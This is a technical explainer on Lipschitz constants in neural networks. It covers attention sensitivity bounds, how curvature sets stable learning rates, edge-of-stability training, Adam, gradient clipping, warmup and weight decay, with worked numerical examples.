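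Soleymani and colleagues found a similar contrast in their two-feature networks. Sensitivity grew exponentially with depth for the specially constructed pairs, but its median and 95th percentile stayed almost flat for random pairs of nearby inputs. They also cite *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* as finding that networks without activation functions can avoid exploding gradients if the input batch has full rank and meets suitable conditions. This is compatible with their theorem, which depends on batches that are close to losing full rank.

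To see whether the mechanism affects real classifiers, they added noise to images. A photograph treated as a matrix of pixels is approximately low-rank, because a few singular values account for most of it. They compared four kinds of noise, matched in total size before they clipped the pixels to the valid range:

| Noise | Effect on the image's rank | Harm to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each pixel | large increase | severe |
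| Changes to singular values only | small | mild |
| One random offset per row | small, sometimes a decrease | severe |
| One random offset per column | small, sometimes a decrease | severe |

The classifiers were a 56-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, all with batch normalisation. Noise that changed only the singular values did much less damage to accuracy and confidence than the other kinds of noise. This agrees with the prediction that adding new directions to an image is more harmful than making changes within its existing directions. But the row and column offsets were also harmful, although they barely raised the rank, so an increase in rank cannot fully explain the damage.

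The link to the theorem is also indirect, because the theorem concerns the rank of a batch, with one row per example, whereas the experiments measured the rank of a single image. A comparison with matching networks without batch normalisation gives more direct evidence that normalisation plays a part. On images of digits and clothing, the normalised networks often stayed accurate under slight noise, then failed abruptly as it increased, while the others usually declined more gradually.

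A training run would come close to the worst case if a feature became nearly constant across a batch. Recording the smallest σ at each normalisation layer would reveal this, since the layer can magnify the backward signal by at most gain/√(σ² + ε).

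## Why does attention have no global Lipschitz constant?

Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant because the tokens determine both the values it averages and the weights of that average. Larger tokens increase both the values and how quickly the weights change with the tokens, so the output's sensitivity can grow with the square of the tokens' size. If the tokens' size is bounded, as normalisation ensures in most transformers, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on that range, though it may be large.

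### The variance in the Jacobian

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same tokens x₁, …, xₙ, each of which is a vector. Let W_Q, W_K and W_V be the matrices that produce them, and let k be the number of entries in a key. The attention logits and the outputs are

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ A xⱼ, where A = W_Qᵀ W_K / √k

fᵢ = W_V (Pᵢ₁x₁ + … + Pᵢₙxₙ)

where the weights Pᵢⱼ are the softmax of row i of the logits.

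Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this function has no finite Lipschitz constant. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and all the weight matrices equal 1, so that sᵢⱼ is just xᵢxⱼ. Differentiating an output with respect to its own token gives

∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = Pᵢᵢ + Pᵢᵢ xᵢ (xᵢ − fᵢ) + Varᵢ

The first term is the token's direct share of the average. The second comes from the change in the token's key, and the third from the change in its query, which shifts every logit in the row. Varᵢ is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights, Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ² − fᵢ².

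Now take three tokens, 0, R and −R. The first token's logits are all zero, so each token gets a weight of 1/3 however large R is. The second term vanishes, the variance is 2R²/3, and the derivative is

2R²/3 + 1/3

This equals 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Since R can be as large as we like, no finite constant covers all inputs.

The same argument works for vector tokens, with a covariance matrix in place of the variance. Adding biases to the queries and keys doesn't, in general, give attention a global Lipschitz constant, because some other token then has a query of zero.

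The slope is this steep only over a short distance. With R = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 57.5. By 0.05 the output reaches 99.3, and it can never pass 100 because it is an average of the tokens. The steep region is about 1/R wide, so it narrows as R grows, even though the maximum slope increases.

### Bounds for inputs of limited size

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, bounded the constant for n tokens that each have length at most R:

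√3 ‖W_V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

For large R, this grows in proportion to R²√n. In masked attention, where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, n + 1 replaces 4n + 1, which roughly halves the bound for long sequences of large tokens. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the constant is also finite, if the inputs are bounded and their number is fixed, for cross-attention, in which the queries come from a different sequence.

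The factor √n comes from tokens that attract attention from many positions. If W_V is the identity and all n positions put their whole attention weight on one token, moving that token by a distance t moves every output by t, so the combined output moves by √n t. Castin and colleagues proved that growth in proportion to √n does occur as long as n is below a limit that rises exponentially with R². In trained BERT and GPT-2, that limit is far beyond any practical sequence length.

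For extremely long sequences, another bound doesn't depend on n at all:

‖W_V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) e^(2‖A‖R²)

With R = 10 and both norms equal to 1, the bound is about 2 × 10⁸⁹, so it has little practical use unless the tokens are small.

Most inputs are much less sensitive than the worst case. If we multiply a typical sequence by a growing factor, each row of attention weights concentrates on a single token, and the variance falls to zero. Castin and colleagues proved that the bound then no longer depends on R and is about ‖W_V‖√n. The exceptions, such as the three-token example, are inputs where two or more tokens tie for the largest logit, and they occupy zero volume in the input space. Real attention is usually less concentrated than this limit, so the result is only a rough guide to trained models.

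Castin and colleagues also measured the norm of the attention Jacobian on news articles and passages from *Alice in Wonderland*, using sequences of up to 100 tokens. In BERT and a randomly initialised GPT-2, the norm grew roughly as n^(1/4), so it doubled when the sequence was 16 times longer, whereas in the worst case it would quadruple. In trained GPT-2, the norm could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer sequences also had larger tokens after normalisation.

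Bounds that use only the sizes of the tokens and weights can't tell concentrated attention from spread-out attention. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, proved a local bound that can:

‖W_V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ maxᵢ ‖M(Pᵢ)‖)

X is the matrix of all the tokens, P is the matrix of attention weights, and M(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Jacobian of softmax when its output is p. The norm of M(p) depends on how the weights are distributed:

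- It is 0 when one token has all the weight.
- It is 1/n when all n tokens have equal weight.
- It reaches its maximum, 1/2, when two tokens have half the weight each.

For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, this bound is about 134, while the Jacobian's actual norm is 67. Castin and colleagues' formula gives 625, but that value must hold for every input of the same size. In theory, the local bound can grow in proportion to n, which is faster than √n. In a test on 5,000 photographs, each divided into 196 tokens, it was still tighter than the earlier bounds in all heads and layers of a large vision transformer.

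Yudin and colleagues then used the softmax factor as a penalty while fine-tuning a smaller image classifier. On a standard 100-class image dataset, accuracy under one adversarial attack rose from 13.1% to 18.9%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%.

### Changing the attention formula

Several designs change the formula to limit the variance term. All of them still need bounded weight matrices, and most need something else as well.

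**L2 attention.** Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance:

sᵢⱼ = −‖W_Q xᵢ − W_K xⱼ‖² / √k

They also required W_Q and W_K to be equal. Each token is then at distance zero from itself, so its own term in the softmax is always 1. A token at distance r, measured in units that absorb the scaling, gets a weight of at most e^(−r²). It therefore adds at most r²e^(−r²) to the variance, an amount that never exceeds 0.37 and is close to zero for distant tokens. The resulting bound doesn't depend on the size of the tokens, and in Euclidean norm it grows slightly faster than √n.

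This protection can fail if the two matrices differ. Some choices of tokens can place a query equally far from every key, with its own key on one side and all the others on the opposite side. The weights are then equal no matter how far apart the keys are, as in the three-token example.

Kim and colleagues measured how each change affected test loss on a language-modelling task that predicts one character at a time. Replacing dot products with L2 distances hardly changed the loss, and tying the matrices raised it slightly. Dividing each attention block by its Lipschitz bound raised it more, though adding layers could offset the increase. With a fixed learning rate, dot-product models failed to train beyond 10 layers, while L2 models with tied matrices trained with 18, the most that fitted on one processor. The best models of each kind reached similar losses, so the main benefit was easier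 training at greater depth.

**Query-key normalisation** divides each query q by √(‖q‖² + ε), does the same to each key, and multiplies their dot product by a scale τ. Every logit then lies between −τ and τ. Multiplying W_Q by ten barely changes the logits, because the division cancels the increase.

Without ε, a query that passes through zero would reverse direction abruptly, and no finite constant could exist. Even with ε, normalising only the queries and keys isn't enough, because the values can still grow. In the three-token example, the derivative becomes approximately

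2Rτ/(3√ε) + 1/3

This grows with R instead of R², but is still unbounded. With τ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, it is larger than the derivative for ordinary attention until R reaches 316. The small constant that keeps the function Lipschitz also makes it very steep for queries near zero.

LipsFormer, the image transformer by Qi and colleagues, uses cosine-similarity attention and normalises the values too, which removes the remaining dependence on R. The large bound on its attention block also contains the factor 1/√ε. If ε is 10⁻⁵, this factor raises the term that came to about 56,000 for 49 tokens to about 18 million.

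Without learning-rate warm-up, LipsFormer reached 81.6% accuracy with cosine attention and 81.3% with L2 attention, but diverged with dot-product attention. LipsFormer has no layer normalisation to limit the size of the tokens, so the divergence doesn't show that dot-product attention would fail in a standard transformer.

**1/d scaling.** The usual divisor √k suits unrelated queries and keys. If their entries have mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a typical size of √k. But if the query and key are identical, their dot product is about k. Dividing by k, which Newhouse and colleagues call d, keeps the logits between −1 and 1 if the root-mean-square (RMS) size of each query and key is at most 1.

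Newhouse and colleagues use an earlier result that attention is 1-Lipschitz in its queries, keys and values if the values also meet this limit. Because all three depend on the same tokens, Newhouse and colleagues divide the output by 3. They measure a change by its RMS size in the token that changes most, so moving every output by t counts as a change of t, without the factor √n.

Keeping activations within that size limit reduces accuracy. A language model with weight norms capped at 1 had a Lipschitz bound of 10 for the whole network, but it predicted only 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline.

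Small logits also prevent attention from concentrating. If they lie between −1 and 1, none of 1,000 tokens can receive more than about 0.7% of the weight. Setting τ to 12 removes this restriction in practice but raises the bound.

For each design, the table gives the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token, at the tokens 0, R and −R with τ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵.

| Attention | R = 1 | R = 10 | R = 100 | Needed for a finite constant, besides bounded weights |
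|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1 | 67 | 6,667 | bounded tokens |
| L2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | equal query and key matrices |
| Normalised queries and keys | 211 | 2,109 | 21,082 | ε above zero and bounded values |
| Cosine similarity | 316 | 316 | 316 | ε above zero |
| 1/d scaling, divided by 3 | 0.33 | 22 | 2,222 | bounded tokens; size at most 1 for the 1-Lipschitz guarantee |

**Subtracting the average.** Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, make the variance reduce sensitivity. Their block subtracts the attention output from the query token:

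x − η Σⱼ Pⱼ A xⱼ

The matrix A that determines the logits also produces the values. If the other tokens stay fixed, the derivative with respect to the query x is the identity minus η times a covariance matrix. As long as η is at most 2/‖Axⱼ‖² for every token, all the eigenvalues of this derivative lie between −1 and 1, so the block is 1-Lipschitz in the query. In the three-token example, the derivative is 1 − 2ηR²/3, which stays between −1/3 and 1 under this condition. The step size η must shrink as the tokens grow. The block's Lipschitz constant with respect to the other tokens is finite but depends on the range of inputs.

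### Bounded tokens and growing weights

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, argue that assuming bounded inputs is not very restrictive, because a transformer has only finitely many possible inputs. This is reasonable for a trained network with fixed weights. But Kim and colleagues had already pointed out that a finite constant can still be too large to be useful, and that the inputs to each attention block depend on the weights of earlier layers.

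Normalisation largely deals with the second difficulty. If a layer rescales each token to an RMS size of 1 and applies gains of 1, every token with 768 entries has length √768, or about 27.7, whatever the earlier layers do. The limit R then depends only on the normalisation layer's parameters, though that layer still contributes its own factor to the product bound.

A finite constant on these inputs may be enough, because training never produces arbitrarily large tokens, but it holds only for the current weights. Suppose a head has 1,000 tokens of length 27.7, keys with 64 entries, and query, key and value matrices of spectral norm 1. Yudin and colleagues also give a slightly tighter version of Castin and colleagues' bound, which is about 6,100 for this head. Doubling both the query and key matrices raises the bound to about 24,300, and doubling the normalisation gains as well raises it to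 about 97,000. In a network without normalisation, growing activations have the same effect as growing gains.

Query-key normalisation removes the first of these causes, so engineers use it to limit the growth of attention logits in large training runs. It doesn't limit the value matrix or a learned τ, so both can still grow.

A low input Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee that attention will learn well. Yudin and colleagues proved that the gradients of the query and key matrices are bounded by the same softmax factor times ‖X‖³ and weight norms. When every position puts nearly all its weight on one token, the factor is close to zero, so these matrices receive almost no gradient and training can hardly change where the head attends.

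## When does the theory predict that training diverges?

Gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature. In a network, the parameter Lipschitz constant bounds the main part of the curvature, so it gives a safe learning rate. A higher rate may still work, because the curvature changes as the weights move, and a run that starts to diverge often reaches a region of lower curvature.

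### From curvature to learning rate

For the loss ½λw², the gradient is λw, so a step with learning rate η replaces w with

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

The weight approaches the minimum at zero if the factor 1 − ηλ is between −1 and 1. If the learning rate η is above 2/λ, the factor is below −1, and the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum in ever larger steps. The function x² has curvature λ = 2, so gradient descent on it diverges when the learning rate is above 1. This is why the earlier example converged with a learning rate of 0.1 and diverged with 1.1.

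With several weights, a quadratic loss splits into independent directions, the eigenvectors of its Hessian, and each follows this rule with its own eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, sets the limit on the learning rate. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with eigenvalues of 20 and 1, for which the limit is 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies the error in the first direction by −0.8. At 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and the run diverges even though the error in the second direction keeps shrinking. In a network, the direction with the largest eigenvalue may lie mostly in one type of block, while the other types could be trained with larger steps.

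### From the parameter constant to curvature

Let G be the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to all its weights, for one example. Differentiating the loss twice gives

Hessian = Gᵀ B G + Σₖ rₖ Hₖ

where B is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs, rₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to output k, and Hₖ is the Hessian of output k with respect to the weights. The first part, the Gauss–Newton term, usually dominates. The second part comes from the network's own curvature and disappears when the network fits the example exactly, because every rₖ is then zero.

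The spectral norm of G never exceeds the parameter Lipschitz constant P. The Gauss–Newton term therefore has norm at most bP², where b is the largest eigenvalue of B. For squared error with a factor of ½, b is 1. For cross-entropy after a softmax, B is the Jacobian of softmax, so b is at most ½.

If the second part is negligible, gradient descent lowers the loss at every step as long as η is below 2/(bP²). Doubling the parameter constant P cuts this threshold to a quarter. A rigorous guarantee also needs a bound on the second part, and the bounds on both parts must hold at all the weights the run passes through. Training with η above the threshold does not necessarily diverge, since the actual sharpness may be far below bP².

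### Two networks that compute the same function

Take a network with two weights, f(x) = w₁w₂x, and train it to output 1 when x is 1. The loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², and its Hessian has rows

(w₂², 2w₁w₂ − 1) and (2w₁w₂ − 1, w₁²)

Wherever w₁w₂ = 1, the loss is zero and the eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂², so the sharpness equals the square of the local parameter constant.

| Weights | Input constant | Local parameter constant | Sharpness | 2/sharpness |
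|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 1 |
| (4, 1/4) | 1 | 4.01 | 16.06 | 0.125 |

Both networks compute f(x) = x, so they have the same input Lipschitz constant, but one stays stable at a learning rate eight times higher. With weights of 100 and 0.01, the sharpness would be 10,000. The input constant alone therefore doesn't determine whether training diverges.

The sharpness at the start doesn't determine when training diverges either. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, Liang and Montúfar (2025) proved an exact limit on the learning rate for this loss, which holds for almost every starting point. Close to a minimum, the limit is the smaller of 1 and 4/(w₁² + w₂²). Near (1, 1) it is 1, as before, but near (4, 1/4) it is 0.249, twice the value in the table. At rates between 0.125 and 0.249, the run can't settle at the nearby minimum but converges to another one.

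For example, if training starts at (4, 0.26) with a learning rate of 0.2, the loss climbs from 0.0008 to 16.7 in seven steps and drops to about 0.01 on the eighth. The weights then settle near (0.73, 1.38), where the sharpness is only 2.4.

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, call this the catapult effect. They studied a two-layer linear network of width n with a single training example and a target of zero. If f is the output and λ the squared local parameter constant, one step changes them to

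new f = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

new λ = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

When ηλ is between 2 and 4, the output f grows at first. But ηλ − 4 is negative, so λ falls, and it falls faster as f grows. Once ηλ is below 2, f shrinks and training converges. When ηλ starts above 4, f and λ increase together and the run diverges.

These equations are exact for the linear network. In experiments on wide ReLU networks trained with squared error, Lewkowycz and colleagues found that training did not diverge at learning rates up to about 12 divided by the initial curvature. The best test accuracy often came from learning rates in the catapult range.

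### Training at the threshold

In real networks, the curvature can also rise during training until it reaches the limit set by the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues trained many kinds of network by gradient descent on the full dataset and tracked the sharpness. While it was below 2/η, it tended to keep rising, which they call progressive sharpening. When it passed 2/η, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction, as the quadratic model predicts. But the runs didn't diverge. The sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η, and the loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

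In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached 200, the oscillation grew for about 215 steps until the loss spiked, and then the loss began falling again. In another run, Cohen and colleagues reduced the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after the sharpness had reached the threshold. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped near 300, which suggests that the learning rate had been limiting it.

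Training that stayed below the threshold throughout would be very slow. The sharpness of a VGG image classifier with batch normalisation rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along the path that gradient descent takes with infinitely small steps. Training with a learning rate below 2 divided by that peak would need at least 16,622 steps, whereas training at a rate of 0.16 finished in 329 steps.

Cohen and colleagues could not say why runs stay at the threshold. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, use a later model with two quantities, the sharpness λ and the displacement x along the steepest direction:

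new x = (1 − ηλ)x

new λ = λ + η(α − βx²)

Here α is the rate at which the sharpness λ would change without oscillation, and β is positive. If α is positive, λ rises until it passes 2/η and x starts to grow. When x² exceeds α/β, λ falls, and once it is back below 2/η the oscillation dies down. If the learning rate η is too high, x grows too large before λ has fallen enough, and the run diverges.

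The model simplifies heavily by following one fixed direction. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that gradient descent on a specially constructed function converges with a final sharpness just below 2/η. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) found that several eigenvalues in a small transformer were 5% to 14% above 2/η at once without divergence, and that the curvature along the steps the optimiser took was equal to 2/η.

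These findings undermine convergence proofs that assume L-smoothness with L below 2/η, because ordinary runs violate that condition. A sharpness above 2/η also doesn't by itself mean that training is about to diverge. The value 2/η applies only to full-batch training. With small random batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable level, although larger learning rates and smaller batches tend to lower it.

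### Momentum and Adam

Optimisers that average gradients over time have higher thresholds. Suppose the optimiser keeps a running average m, replaces it at each step with βm + (1 − β) × gradient, and moves the weight by −ηm. At the threshold on the loss ½λw², the weight alternates between 1 and −1. Each step then has length 2, so m must alternate between 2/η and −2/η. The averaging rule requires

2/η = −β(2/η) + (1 − β)λ

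and therefore λ = (2 + 2β)/((1 − β)η). With the common choice β = 0.9, the threshold is 38/η. The averaging raises it because gradients of alternating sign mostly cancel.

Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, keeps a running average of gradients and divides each weight's step by the root-mean-square size of that weight's recent gradients, which in effect gives each weight its own learning rate. The relevant curvature is therefore the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after each row is divided by the root-mean-square gradient of the corresponding weight. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found that in full-batch training with Adam, this quantity rises to about 38/η and stays there. Strictly, the formula for this threshold describes a version of Adam whose divisors stay fixed, but it matched the real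 optimiser well.

The division makes Adam insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 100 multiplies both the Hessian and the gradients by 100, so their ratio doesn't change. Qi and colleagues make the broader claim that Adam is robust to changes in a network's Lipschitz constant, while stochastic gradient descent is highly sensitive to them. The scale argument only partly supports this claim, because the preconditioned sharpness rises if the gradients shrink while the curvature stays the same. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) analyses Adam's stability in terms of this sharpness.

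Adam also does not keep the ordinary sharpness down. When the weights oscillate in a steep direction, their gradients grow, so Adam divides the updates by larger numbers, which can let the run move into steeper regions. Cohen and colleagues observed the ordinary sharpness rising long after the preconditioned sharpness had levelled off.

### Why clipping helps

Pascanu and colleagues recommended gradient clipping because they expected slope and curvature to explode together. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, turned this into a precise assumption:

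‖Hessian‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁ ‖gradient‖

L-smoothness is the special case L₁ = 0. For example, the function eʷ + e⁻ʷ is not L-smooth, because its curvature grows without bound, but it satisfies the assumption with L₀ = 2 and L₁ = 1. Suppose a run starts at w = 10, where the slope is about 22,000. With a fixed learning rate, the run diverges unless η is below about 0.0009. At that rate, it moves so slowly near the minimum that it takes more than 4,000 steps to get within 0.001 of it. If we clip the gradient to 1 and use a rate of 0.25, the run gets equally close in 47 steps.

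Zhang and colleagues proved that the advantage of clipped descent over a fixed learning rate can be arbitrarily large. With a fixed learning rate, the worst-case number of steps grows almost in proportion to the largest gradient among weights whose loss is no higher than at the start, while with clipping it doesn't depend on that gradient. *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex $(L_0,L_1)$-Smooth Functions* (2025) extends the theory to noisy gradients on convex losses, though a network's loss is generally not convex.

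The assumption is based on observations by Zhang and colleagues, who estimated curvature while training a recurrent language model and found that it rose with the gradient norm. The relation was weaker for image classifiers. They explain the relation informally by noting that in deep linear networks the gradient and the Hessian contain many of the same products of weight matrices.

But the two-weight network violates the assumption. The gradient is zero at every minimum, while the sharpness there, w₁² + w₂², can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed L₀ and L₁ work for all values of the weights. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025) show in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* that the assumption can fail for simple two-layer networks even with an L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights to the loss.

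Gradient clipping limits the length of a step but doesn't change the curvature. On a quadratic with curvature 16, a learning rate of 0.2 is above the stability limit of 0.125. Clipping gradients to 1 keeps the weight from diverging, but the weight never converges either. It ends up jumping back and forth across the minimum in steps of 0.2.

Nor can clipping repair a gradient that has already overflowed. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.utils.clip_grad*, from a widely used training library, computes the norm of all the gradients together and multiplies each of them by

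maximum norm / (total norm + 10⁻⁶)

whenever this factor is below 1. If one entry is infinite, the total norm is infinite and the factor is zero. Every finite gradient becomes zero, and the infinite one becomes NaN, because zero times infinity has no defined value. If one entry is already NaN, the factor is NaN too and spoils every gradient. The function can raise an error in these cases, but by default it doesn't. A related function limits each entry separately, which would turn an infinity into the largest permitted value but leave a NaN in place. The safe response is to skip the update.

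### Depth

The two-weight example extends to a chain of n weights that all equal K, with Kⁿ as the target. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is Kⁿ⁻¹, so the sharpness is nK²ⁿ⁻².

| Weights in the chain | K | Sharpness | 2/sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 570,000 | 0.0000035 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.0016 | 1,200 |

These values are exact for the chain. When every layer has constant 1, the step-size limit is inversely proportional to depth, and when the constants are slightly above 1, it falls exponentially with depth. When the constants are below 1, the limit is very high, but training needs large steps because the gradient has almost vanished.

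For a general network of n layers with constants up to K, the earlier bound on the parameter constant gives the same pattern: the Gauss–Newton term is at most bγ²nK²ⁿ⁻² times the squared length of the input. This is a theorem about a learning rate that is guaranteed to be safe. The claim that deeper networks actually diverge at lower rates is a heuristic, because the product bound greatly overstates the sensitivity of most networks and residual scaling can remove the dependence on depth. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that progressive sharpening was weaker in shallow networks, which fits the prediction. Batch normalisation breaks the link to K, since Soleymani and colleagues showed that the parameter constant can explode even when no weight matrix has norm above 1.

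### Warmup

If the curvature is high at the start and then falls, the learning rate should start low and rise. This happens at first in the two-weight network when both weights start at the same small value. If w is their shared value, the sharpness is the larger of 1 − w² and 3w² − 1, so it falls from 1 to ½ as w² rises to ½, then climbs to 2 at the minimum. The limit on the learning rate therefore rises from 2 to 4 and then falls to 1. Alimisis and colleagues proved that, in this type of network, gradient descent with infinitely small steps first lowers the sharpness and then raises it.

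They build a theory of warmup on an assumption that ties curvature to the loss:

‖Hessian‖ ≤ H₀ + H₁ (loss − lowest possible loss)

If H₀ is 1 and H₁ is 10, the curvature limit falls from 51 to 2 as the excess loss falls from 5 to 0.1, so a learning rate equal to the inverse of that limit rises from about 0.02 to 0.5. Alimisis and colleagues proved that such a schedule converges faster than any fixed rate for losses that satisfy the assumption. They also proved that the assumption holds for several simple networks, including deep linear networks whose layers have matching weight norms and a transformer with one attention layer and an L2 penalty. *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a curvature limit that depends on a power of the excess loss.

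For full-sized transformers, the explanation is still a heuristic with some experimental support. In language models of 70 to 410 million parameters, the estimated curvature fell roughly in line with the loss for much of early training. In the 70-million-parameter model, this phase covered only about 20% of the total reduction in loss, and the curvature then rose again. The rival assumption by Zhang and colleagues can imply the wrong change to the learning rate here, because gradient norms sometimes increase early in training, and under that assumption the learning rate should then decrease.

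Kalra and Barkeshli found that warmup can itself reduce the curvature. As the learning rate rises, it can cross 2/sharpness and set off small catapults that push the run towards flatter regions. *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2021) had reported the same flattening. Across several architectures, Kalra and Barkeshli found that warmup helped mainly by letting the network tolerate a higher final learning rate. For a given final rate, a longer warmup added little.

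Their account also predicts that, with plain gradient descent, warmup should help less for networks whose initial outputs are small, including standard transformers with normalisation, because they start in flat regions of the loss. With Adam, the preconditioned sharpness usually starts high, so warmup still helps. Changing the starting value of Adam's average of squared gradients lowered the initial preconditioned sharpness and gave benefits similar to those of warmup.

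The learning rate schedule can also affect the Lipschitz constant. *Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints* (Sung, Kratsios and Forman, 2025) proves that if the learning rate eventually decays fast enough, a two-layer network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input stays below a limit with high probability. In the paper's small experiments, however, networks trained at a constant rate were about as smooth as those trained with decay, so decay may not be what keeps the Lipschitz constant low in practice.

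### Weight decay

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. Qi and colleagues argue that this reduces the network's Lipschitz constant and therefore the risk of unstable training. The bounds support the claim about the Lipschitz constant. Shrinking all the matrices of a 50-layer network by 1% multiplies the limit on the Gauss–Newton term by 0.99⁹⁸, or about 0.37, so the guaranteed learning rate is 2.7 times higher. The claim about unstable training is a heuristic, because the gradient part of the same step can enlarge the weights by more than the decay shrinks them.

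The heuristic works well in the two-weight network. The sharpness at a minimum equals w₁² + w₂², the quantity that weight decay reduces, so a run at (4, 1/4) drifts towards the flatter region around (1, 1).

Weight decay can instead lower the maximum stable learning rate for a weight matrix that feeds into a normalisation layer. Halving such a matrix doubles its gradient, as explained earlier, and quadruples the curvature.

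An L2 penalty also makes the limit harder to predict. For the two-weight loss without a penalty, Liang and Montúfar found a smooth boundary between starting points that converge and those that diverge. Adding the penalty made the boundary fractal, so near it an arbitrarily small change in the initial weights can decide whether training converges. Farid found a similar pattern in a small tanh network with a separate learning rate for each layer. The boundary between learning rates at which the network trained and those at which it diverged was still jagged when magnified 25 times.

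## Why do networks with unlike blocks complicate the theory?

Most networks train with a single learning rate for all their weights. If some blocks respond much more strongly than others to a change in their weights, the rate has to be low enough for the most sensitive block, and the rest train slowly. This problem is much worse in transformers than in convolutional networks, which partly explains why engineers train transformers with Adam instead of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

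### Similar and dissimilar blocks

Qi and colleagues call blocks homogeneous if their Jacobians have a similar form, and heterogeneous if they don't. Their example of a homogeneous network is ResNet, which repeats convolutions. A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Like a linear layer, it is linear in its input, so its Jacobian depends only on its weights. A transformer is heterogeneous because it alternates feed-forward blocks, which consist mostly of linear layers, with attention blocks, whose Jacobians depend strongly on the input tokens.

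Doubling the weights of a linear layer doubles its Jacobian at every input, whereas doubling the query and key matrices of an attention block quadruples the attention logits and has an effect on the Jacobian that varies with the tokens. For the earlier tokens 0, 10 and −10, the derivative of the first output rises from 67 to 267. But if one token already has nearly all the attention weight, the derivative hardly changes.

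Qi and colleagues conclude that one learning rate suits every block of a ResNet because the blocks have comparable Lipschitz constants, while a transformer needs a rate low enough for its most sensitive block. Suppose the loss has curvature 100 in one block and 1 in another. The best single learning rate is 2/(100 + 1), or about 0.02, and gradient descent then takes about 345 steps to shrink the error a thousandfold. With separate rates of 0.01 and 1, it removes the error in one step.

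However, Jacobians of the same form can differ greatly in size. Two linear layers with spectral norms of 1 and 100 are homogeneous by this definition, although their Lipschitz constants differ by a factor of 100.

A block's input Lipschitz constant also doesn't determine the learning rate it can tolerate. In the earlier two-weight network with weights 4 and 1/4, the first layer has an input constant of 4, but the curvature with respect to its weight is only (1/4)² = 1/16, because the second layer multiplies any change in that weight's output by 1/4. The curvature for the second weight is 4² = 16. The layer with the larger input constant can therefore take much larger steps. To find out whether one rate suits all blocks, we have to measure how the loss responds to their weights.

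### Sensitivity of untrained networks

Qi and colleagues tested their account by measuring how much whole networks magnify random disturbances. They took 10 random inputs, disturbed each in 10 random directions, and recorded the largest ratio of output change to input change. The networks were untrained and 1,024 units wide, with 12 layers by default. Qi and colleagues doubled every initial weight matrix to imitate the growth of weights during training.

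The next experiment varied the depth from 1 to 64 layers. In a transformer with dot-product attention, the measured sensitivity rose quickly with depth and exceeded the FP16 limit of 65,504 at 64 layers. A 64-layer ResNet had a sensitivity of about 1,000. Removing the residual connections made the ResNet's sensitivity rise much faster, and removing normalisation gave the dot-product transformer infinite values beyond 16 layers.

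The transformer and the ResNet differ in more than their types of block. The ResNet normalises inside its branches, computing

x + BN(Conv(ReLU(BN(Conv(x)))))

where BN is batch normalisation and Conv is a convolution. Each convolution feeds straight into a normalisation layer, which cancels the doubling of its weights. The transformer is post-norm, so its normalisation layers sit on the main path and don't cancel the doubling inside its branches. Qi and colleagues acknowledge the different placement. When they varied the scale of the initial weights, it strongly affected the dot-product transformer but not the ResNet, as this difference predicts.

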